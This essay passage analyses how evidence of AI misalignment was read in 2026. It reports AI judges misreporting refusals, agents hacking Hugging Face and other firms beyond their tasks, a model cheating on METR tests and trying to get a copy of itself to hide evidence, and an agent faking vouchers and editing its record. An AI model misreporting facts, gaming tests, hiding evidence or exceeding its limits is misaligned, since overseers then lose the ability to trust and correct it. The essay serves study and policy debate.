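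This experiment gives no sign that models go easier on themselves than on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered wrongly 82% of the time when judging its own refusals, and Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 answered wrongly slightly more often when judging a related model's refusals. Because every refusal came from a Claude model, the experiment also can't show whether the judges were favoring Claude models or defending a principle. Distinguishing the two would require refusals by GPT or Gemini models.

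Judges from other developers did much better here. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about and did not search as hard for subjects that might sway the others.

The judge had a factual question to answer, even though many people would sympathise with a model that refused to help with mass surveillance, and might be glad that the judge sympathised too. If the judge will misreport a fact to protect conduct it approves of, its verdicts are reliable only as long as it approves of the right conduct. An AI reader might also sympathise with a misaligned AI that had resisted its operators and explained its reasons well.

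Lynch and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was a stricter definition under which even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance. It cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 86% to 7%, but the model gave no usable label in another 76% of calls, mostly because it declined to judge. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92% of the time under the same definition. The second fix kept the original question and added an official option to decline. Claude judges mostly chose that option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 27% of calls. A refusal to judge is much less dangerous than a wrong verdict, because people can see that a verdict is missing and ask someone else.

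Changing the instructions can also make apparent misconduct look more innocent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only one tool after that tool malfunctioned. This looked like deliberate deception, but the model stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking copied answers from its practice problems into a solution that was supposed to work generally. It stopped when it had to note after each step whether it was at risk of doing this, and the essay attributes the original copying to poor judgement.

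That is probably right for Gemini, since the new instructions answered a real question. The result for Kimi is more ambiguous. A model with poor judgement might stop because the question made it think, while a model that knew it was cheating might stop because it realised somebody was checking. Models sometimes recognise tests, which makes such results harder to interpret.

### Overstated uncertainty about tobacco products

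Most people never read an evaluation transcript. They ask an AI assistant what the evidence means, and the assistant may add doubt of its own. In a small informal test in 2026, someone with no clinical training asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about smoking and nicotine and scored the 40 answers against published research.

All four assistants correctly said that vaping is safer than smoking. But 28 of the 40 answers contained at least one factual inaccuracy, and 35 framed the evidence in a way that the tester considered at least slightly misleading. Seven of the eight answers about whether heated tobacco is safer than cigarettes exaggerated how much remains unknown. The assistants did better on some well-known myths. For example, all four correctly explained that nicotine is not what makes cigarettes cause cancer.

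The assistants mostly understated how much a smoker might gain by switching to another product, which hardly helps companies that sell such products. They did not question whether smoking kills, as the tobacco industry once did. The test also does not suggest that they understated the benefit intentionally. They may have picked up their caution from health agencies, or from training that rewards caveats.

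The numbers are rough as well. One person did all the scoring, asked each question only once, and used free versions of the assistants, two of which changed during the test. Experts disagree about some of these products, so some of what he counted as misleading may have been defensible caution. He also used one Claude model to refine his scoring guide and tested another.

Still, a habit of adding caveats could affect how people judge evidence of misalignment. An official who asked an assistant to summarise a troubling evaluation might learn, accurately, that the test was artificial and that experts disagree. The assistant would be doing what journalists and officials did when they repeated the tobacco industry's doubts in good faith. If many officials use the same assistant, they may also mistake its caution for the independent opinion of several advisers. A misaligned AI would then benefit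 from this doubt without having done anything to create it.

### Checking the readers

The Hugging Face investigation provides strong evidence for the value of fuller records. The investigators proposed that OpenAI select transcripts by a simple, transparent search, and asked for the information needed to check that the set was complete. They first made such a proposal on 3 August and said they could proceed without the extra data if they described the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting the data would have taken much longer, but it later supplied most of what they requested. The fuller set led to the most important corrections to their account, which even a better reader could not have made without the added data.

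Records of what agents did can't show why training made them do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like investigators to see experiments in which developers remove particular parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. These experiments could help investigators distinguish error from intent without having to rely on the agents' own explanations.

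Another possible safeguard is to use AI readers from several developers. In the experiment on judges, the Claude models' judgments would have differed from GPT-5.5's on most of the transcripts, so people would have known which ones to check. Different models may still share some errors, such as a tendency to accept whatever reasoning they read. A company might also refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, though it could run an openly available model on its own computers.

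Developers can also avoid telling an AI judge how its verdict will be used, much as the teachers in Needleman's study rated children without knowing their lead levels. The judge can often infer the purpose from the wording of its task, however, and Lynch and colleagues caution that leaving out the consequence does not remove every clue. Developers could therefore run a sample of cases twice, stating opposite consequences in the two runs, and distrust any judge whose answers change.

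Human checks work well against common errors. If an AI reader misreports 5% of transcripts, a person who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But a deliberately misleading reader would need to misreport only the few transcripts that mattered most. If it misreported five out of 1,300, the same check would have only about a 21% chance of including any of them. Sixty of these transcripts would also be longer than 450 novels combined, so in practice people have to check short passages, and they should probably choose many of them for their importance.

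The investigators did something similar by asking the analysing agents to set out the evidence for each important claim clearly enough for a person to judge it. That helps to catch invented evidence, and the industry-archive tool described earlier goes further by having an ordinary program check every quotation against its source. Neither method detects what an AI reader has left out, and omission was GPT-5.6 Sol's most serious failing. To measure omissions, investigators could plant transcripts whose contents they already know and count how many the reader reports.

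Greenblatt thinks such work is getting harder faster than better AI is making it easier. The agents in July wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language, and he does not expect future agents always to do so. They were also not much more capable than people in general, and he expects later incidents to involve far more activity. His judgement rests largely on one hurried investigation by three people. A better-prepared team might manage considerably more, but it would still need a company to give it the records.

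## How the AI incidents of 2026 were interpreted

Few people have read the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, and most heard about it from two companies and the commentators who responded to them. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not yet know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. As far as anyone knows, no AI took part in the argument that followed, so it shows how people respond to a warning shot when only people dispute it.

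Hardly anyone denied that the break-in had happened. People disagreed mostly about what had caused it, who was to blame, and whether it showed anything about more capable AI.

### A warning shot

In July, OpenAI described the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident" by models that were "hyperfocused" on solving a test of hacking skill. The company first called it a "warning shot", for itself and for the world, on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It named four kinds of misaligned behaviour behind the attack: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals.

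Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that people in the industry had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent it.

The best evidence for this reading comes from before the attack. OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that elaborate cheating, which training had rewarded, became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. In May, METR had published a report on agents from four large developers, which, according to The Decoder, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The July attack was unusually large, but this earlier evidence shows that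 it was not an anomaly produced by one test.

It is less clear how large a danger the attack points to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early case of an AI that had "gone rogue", but notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2025 that institutions could keep AI under control, changed their minds in part. According to The Indian Express, they now accept that companies' basic controls were worse than they had expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weak controls. But they point out that the agents were still working on assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. The attack is good evidence that agents will break rules to finish a task, but much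 weaker evidence that they would resist being shut down.

### Publicity

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought the story was mainly public relations. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he traced the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was too dangerous. He said that calling the technology dangerous in such announcements also implies that it is powerful, and so deserves large investments and a privileged position with regulators.

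OpenAI's July statement gives him some support. In it, OpenAI used the headline to present the break-in as a partnership with the victim, included a chart of how well various models hack, and told defenders that they would need models like these. Klonick (2026), a law professor, adds in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in its programme for trusted users, which made the victim a customer for the skills that had been used against it. She argues that OpenAI faced a real crisis shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public, and described its own failure in awed language. She does not believe that it arranged the attack.

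The August disclosures make any stronger claim very hard to believe. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures, and OpenAI must have expected such coverage. The company also delayed some training runs, which is too expensive to make sense as advertising.

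Thickstun did not deny the break-in either. He thought the same skills would help defenders at least as much as attackers, so computer systems might well become safer over time. This forecast about security could be right even if OpenAI's agents are badly misaligned.

### Corporate wrongdoing

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, also called the July statement marketing, but she thought it played the matter down. In a post quoted by The National, she wrote that Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security flaws, and it turned out to be OpenAI. She would have expected a person to go to prison, but instead the press was discussing "rogue" models and what they could do.

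In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins made a similar complaint. He said the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in weakening the models' guardrails, running the models in a badly isolated environment, and monitoring them too loosely to stop them in time.

Thickstun's complaint and Gebru's are compatible, because a company can exaggerate its product's abilities and minimise its own responsibility in the same press release.

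The August reports considerably strengthened the charge of recklessness. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents had regained internet access by the time OpenAI finished rebuilding the service they had abused. The company's monitoring did not flag them until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

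The known damage also grew. In late July OpenAI said that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, though many of these cases were unrelated to Hugging Face. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI also seems to have known for months, but not disclosed, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages.

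There is less evidence that the attack was a crime disguised as an accident, and negligence fits the record better. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Nobody has produced an instruction to attack Hugging Face. Hutchins himself pointed out that hacking law generally depends on whether someone acted knowingly.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said nobody would stop to admire the chemical. His comparison also shows why a model can still be dangerous even if the company is to blame, since a chemical that eats through containers is dangerous even when a more careful company owns it.

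### Poor containment and misleading language

Many security specialists saw an ordinary failure to secure a test properly. Klonick quotes one of them, Dan Guido, calling it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Other critics thought human-like language kept the public from seeing this.

In a popular post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI, and wrote that agents became giddy, desperately wanted things, and died. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents feel nothing and cannot die because they were never alive. He argued that such language distracts people from the lax testing, misleads them about why the agents behaved as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus (2026) reprints most of Seth's reply in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

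Seth's objection to the claims about giddiness and death is sound, because nobody could establish either from a log of text. His claim that agents simply follow their code, as water runs downhill, explains less. No programmer wrote code for attacking Hugging Face, and the behaviour came out of training that OpenAI did not fully understand. People say that a chess program is "trying" to win without supposing that it is conscious, and this helps them predict its next move. Describing the agents as "trying to fool the scorer" likewise helps predict what they did after they already had the answers. Seth also granted that they had done "unexpectedly bad things".

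In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio points out that nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model rather than independent wrongdoers. The scale of the attack is therefore weaker evidence that misconduct is common among AI systems than it first appears. However, the copies also share any flaw in the model, which is a concern. Salvaggio goes too far in saying that OpenAI turned off every safety mechanism. The company said that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out some of the safeguards in its public products.

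In late October, the journalist Eoin Higgins argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that commentators had repeated the industry's account of how powerful the agents were. He is right that the outside investigators had no permission to examine OpenAI's safeguards, and that this leaves a large gap in what the public knows. He also writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, but Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI believes the habit of coordinating carried over from other training, in which it had taught models to delegate work to one another.

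The image of an open door is also only partly accurate. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, used it about some of the accounts that the agents had entered on other services. The owners of those accounts had left their login details exposed in public. But the agents also found flaws in other companies' software that were unknown to the makers. The image does not fit those flaws, even if a careful tester would have blocked the agents' way.

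The August reports did not settle these arguments. Salvaggio argued against the word "rogue" using details from the same reports that alarmed Cotra. Each side could find support in the tens of thousands of messages, and few people had time to read enough of them to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor partly changed their minds, which shows that new evidence could still sway a sceptic, but most of those arguing in public came out of August with more material to support the positions they already held.

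### Tests that somebody set up wrongly

Other developers had incidents of their own. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* compares the companies' explanations.

| Developer | How the AI reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test environment was wrongly connected | Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations |
| Google | The test environment was wrongly connected | A Gemini model guessed login details and entered the systems of three companies |
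| Meta | The test environment was wrongly connected | A model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed a company's internal systems |
| OpenAI | Agents broke through the restrictions | Agents attacked Hugging Face |

The first three may not be independent evidence that testers often make this mistake, because a single contractor, Irregular, was involved in the tests at all three companies. The mistake may be partly due to how Irregular set up its tests. The models' behaviour is harder to explain by the shared contractor, because three developers had trained the models separately.

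A misconfigured test explains how an AI was able to reach a real company, and the model acting against its instructions explains why it went ahead. A break-in may require both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one test in 100 has an unintended internet connection, and that a model misuses such a connection one time in ten. Then 10,000 tests will produce about ten break-ins. Halving either the number of faulty tests or the model's tendency to misuse a connection would prevent about five of them.

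The two repairs, tightening the tests and retraining the model, have different effects once the model is deployed. Customers often give an agent internet access to do its job, so it can get online without any mistake by a tester. Tightening the tests does nothing to change how the agent then behaves. Retraining may change it, but a developer that only retrains the model has no other safeguard if the training fails.

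How far each explanation applies varies from case to case. In one of Anthropic's incidents, testers told Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. Unless the model realised that the target was real, it was arguably doing what they had asked, and the mistake was almost entirely theirs. At OpenAI, agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Google's and Meta's cases are hard to judge without knowing exactly what limits the testers had set and whether the models recognised that they had passed them.

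A company has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation. A wrongly connected test sounds quick to fix, whereas a model that ignores limits raises doubts about the product. Meta stressed that its model had not escaped from anything, which may be accurate but does not explain why the model altered another company's systems.

The diagnosis also affects what lawmakers do. Klonick argues that a power to switch off AI addresses the problem of a machine that is too strong, which is how OpenAI framed the incident. She prefers mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Liability has the advantage of not requiring anyone to settle the diagnosis first. If OpenAI had to pay for damage at Hugging Face, it would have a reason to improve both its tests and its models. Narayanan and Kapoor support liability for similar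 reasons and would apply it to internal tests as well as released products.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Several critics accuse AI companies of reversing the tobacco strategy by exaggerating how dangerous their product is. One of them, Kayser-Bril, notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disasters. He adds that some executives called in March 2023 for a pause in developing new language models, but that none of them paused. In his view, talk of extinction distracted from discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms just as Europe was negotiating its AI law.

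Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that if only the makers can understand a technology, only they can credibly define its risks. Regulators depend on the company for evidence whether it exaggerates the danger or, as tobacco companies did, denies it.

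However, there is no AI equivalent of the Plaza Hotel papers. Kayser-Bril infers the strategy from what executives said and who benefited, and he thinks they more likely seized on a story that worked than agreed on one in secret. Without such papers, it is hard to tell whether an executive sincerely fears the technology or merely finds fear useful.

The journalist Casey Newton replied to the charge in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had attacked a business partner, and law enforcement had become involved. He doubted that any benefit from looking powerful could outweigh that. He compared the critics to people who say that climate scientists are in it for the money. This comparison is weak, because climate scientists do not sell the fuel they warn about. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and a determined critic could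 use that against him as well.)

A better reply is that if the warnings were only advertising, companies would be expected to avoid the kinds that attract regulators, delay products or frighten customers. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher and critic of OpenAI's framing, told Straight Arrow that the companies had brought the backlash against AI on themselves. But the warnings may be aimed at investors, who could be impressed by an announcement that frightens everyone else. And large companies sometimes welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with.

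Some people who support the warnings shared this kind of suspicion. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomes the letter as a landmark, but gives perhaps a 30% chance to the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it.

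Such suspicion could affect a decision to shut an AI down. Suppose the cloud company from earlier, with its estimate at 8% and its shutdown threshold at 10%, receives an alarming report from the AI's developer. If the company thinks the developer would issue such a report 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, its estimate should rise to about 12%, which is above the threshold. If it thinks the developer would issue the report 90% of the time either way, its estimate should stay at 8%. The belief that warnings are marketing can therefore lead the company to keep the AI running even if no one disputes the facts in the report.

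That calculation assumes that the cloud company has only the developer's word. It did not apply to Hugging Face, which had its own logs of the intrusion and published first. A suspicious listener has much more reason to believe evidence from a victim, or from investigators who can see the developer's records.

### Worried citizens and divided officials

American polls taken after the attack show that the public was worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found more support for slowing AI than for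 stopping it.

The *Los Angeles Times* article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey for the Associated Press in which 64% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

One of the few comparisons over time suggests that the incidents did not cause all of this concern. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before anyone had heard of the attack. People may have been worried already, or the news may have affected other opinions that Quinnipiac had not measured before.

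The wording of a question also makes a large difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post in which only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In that survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which is closer to what had happened.

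None of these questions covered what people thought had caused the attack on Hugging Face. In the closest one, Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. So blaming people for AI's dangers was common among the public as well as among critics of OpenAI. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people would be inclined to doubt a warning from those leaders.

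Officials disagreed more openly. Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's disclosure "extremely alarming" and asked for compulsory independent testing. Within days, two other members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as a reason for it. The attack gave the bill publicity but had not shaped its requirements. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of any attack. The bill's duty to report dangerous events also excluded those that happened during structured testing, where this one began.

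President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and he called warnings about the technology a "hoax". In September he met the heads of several AI companies, who signed a promise to police themselves. The Associated Press survey found that two-thirds of the public disapproved of how he was handling AI. A large majority evidently wanted more control over the technology, but Trump, who was best placed to impose it, did not accept the reason for it.

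### What an AI could borrow

An AI that wanted to play down the attack could have relied entirely on arguments that people had already made sincerely. It could have accurately quoted Thickstun to an investor, Guido to an engineer and Seth to a philosopher, and left out whatever they had conceded.

Nothing in the public record suggests that an AI manufactured this doubt. The critics signed their names, and many had good arguments. Most of them didn't favour delay either. Gebru expected prosecutions, and Klonick wanted new laws. But the members of a group that must act together could all want action and still disagree about whether to restrain the model, punish the company or repair the test. For example, a government that blames the company may fine it but let the model keep running.

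One smaller incident came closer to an AI disputing evidence about its own conduct. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government-funded body that tests AI, reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get harmful code into a public software project. According to Techdirt, the agent invented several people to vouch for the code. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It was defending a single piece of code to the project's volunteer maintainers, probably to finish its task, and didn't need to persuade a government or a cloud company. Something else the agent had done set off the institute's security alert.

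## Rules for stopping an AI, and how experts disagree about the evidence

A security alert goes off when an agent does something engineers have already decided to treat as dangerous, and the agent can't change that decision by arguing. A rule for pausing or withdrawing a whole AI system could work in much the same way if its writers decided beforehand what evidence would trigger it, who would judge that evidence, and what the response would be. Most of the rules in force at the end of 2026 specify the response fairly clearly but leave the evidence to someone's judgement.

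### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards strict enough for such a model. A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

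Some of these thresholds would be hard to apply in time. One sign of Critical ability in AI research is that a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. By then the acceleration would be well under way. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but people could argue for a long time about whether a model qualified.

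OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees the decision. So the people who decide whether the evidence is strong enough work for the company that would lose money by stopping.

Misalignment affects the decision to halt only indirectly. OpenAI's list of "research categories" includes deceiving overseers and deliberately doing badly on tests. If a model shows such behaviour and also has High or Critical abilities, its safeguards must be able to withstand it. A model that deceived its testers but was not very capable would not trigger a halt. This makes some sense, because a weak model can't do much damage, but it means the decision depends on the ability tests being right.

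OpenAI also formally tracks a danger only if it can measure that danger. A long dispute about how to measure loss of control could therefore keep it out of the categories that lead to a halt.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework divided safety experts. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for leaving very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

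OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to covering misalignment. It has three tiers for loss of control. In the top tier, a model is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". This still describes a model's capabilities rather than its goals, and OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. But a company couldn't dismiss the top tier by pointing out that the evidence was inconclusive, because inconclusive monitoring is part of the definition.

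Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

### What governments can order

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model and require its provider to reduce a risk if the test raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where it thinks this necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

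Serious concern is a much lower standard than proof of harm, and the company does not decide whether it has been met. Loss of control is one of the four main risks in the EU's code of practice, so the Commission could act on misalignment. However, a provider could dispute for a long time whether a concern was "substantiated". The power to withdraw models applies to those on the European market, so it would be less useful against an unreleased model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

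California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include one form of misaligned behaviour, a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The duty does not cover deception during a test designed to elicit it, and the state cannot order a shutdown. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

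The Californian law also gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises in their published frameworks, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

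The result depended on how METR scored the model's frequent cheating. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

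No company is known to have promised to stop at a particular time horizon. But suppose one had:

| The company must pause at | Cheating fails (11.3 hours) | Cheating discarded (71 hours) | Cheating succeeds (over 270 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 40 hours | Continue | Pause | Pause |
| 100 hours | Continue | Continue | Pause |

With a limit of 40 or 100 hours, two honest people could look at the same runs, agree about what the model did, and still disagree about whether the company had to stop.

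It would only partly help to pause whenever the tests can't rule out that the model has reached the limit. METR's 95% confidence interval was 5 to 40 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) when METR discarded it. If the limit were 30 hours, the company would pause either way, because both intervals include it. But only the second interval includes 100 hours, so with that limit the company would again be arguing about how to score the cheating.

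Counting these attempts as failures makes sense because a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, and most real tasks don't come with hidden answers. But the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. For a stopping rule, it matters most that somebody decides how to count these attempts before seeing the result.

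METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the High threshold in that category. These judgements may well be right, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the test that outsiders could best have used to check the judgements did not produce a robust result.

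The same evaluation found evidence of misalignment. Besides cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model also tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, and within days copies of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework did not require the company to stop because of this conduct alone.

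METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but an executive could fairly ask what result would count as good news. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

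### Disagreement about facts and about proof

Surveys show that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so the figures may not represent the field well.

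In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people debate their forecasts for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%.

In a follow-up the next year, the institute asked 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. The two groups ended up nearly as far apart as they had begun, with medians of about 20% and 0.12%. Misunderstanding seems to have explained little of this gap. The groups agreed fairly well about the next few years and differed mostly about the longer run. They thought one of the developments that would bring them closer was independent evaluators finding, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, though most of the gap would have remained.

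A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts accounts for some of the disagreement elsewhere. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as avoiding shutdown.

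These disagreements are about facts, or at least about forecasts. Whether they lead to disagreement about action depends on what the action costs. If a precaution costs 1% of the damage it would prevent, then by the simple calculation used for the cloud company, anyone who puts the danger at 3% should take it, and anyone who puts it at 0.38% should not. If it costs 0.1%, both should take it, despite their different forecasts. The 2023 survey fits this quite well. About 70% of the researchers wanted AI safety research, a cheap precaution, to get more priority, although their estimates of the danger varied enormously.

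People can also agree about a danger and disagree about how much proof to demand. The surveys reveal much less about this, because their questions were mostly about how likely various outcomes were, not what evidence would justify switching an AI off. The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse in public debate. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes two critics of OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to "rogue" as an account of what caused the attack, because she thought people were mistaking faulty rewards on an assigned task for autonomy. The AI researcher David Krueger said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk. His complaint was about how much risk a company may impose on others while the causes are still in dispute.

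### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

Krueger had already helped write the main warning against demanding too much proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating AI may never get it. Developers choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A technology can also seem safe until it suddenly isn't. Nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger* led engineers to neglect warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

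They also compare the language by printing three anonymous quotations and inviting the reader to guess which concern AI. One comes from a doctor who spoke to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations are surprisingly hard to tell apart. This shows that calls for more evidence can delay action in any field. It doesn't show that the people making them want delay, since an honest sceptic might use the same words, as with the Frank Statement of 1954.

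Casper and colleagues single out *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. They point out that five of the seventeen, including a vice-president at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the omission doesn't refute the article, and its central claim is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which are costly or hard to reverse. They also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reports, all of which would produce evidence.

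One argument for their position is that heavy restrictions can also do harm. A government that bans a useful system on a false alarm deprives people of its benefits and may find it harder to act on the next warning. But their milestones, such as a classification of risks and research on how much AI adds to each, have no obvious point of completion, so a party that wanted delay could always say they remained unmet. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and think existing reports arguably meet them already.

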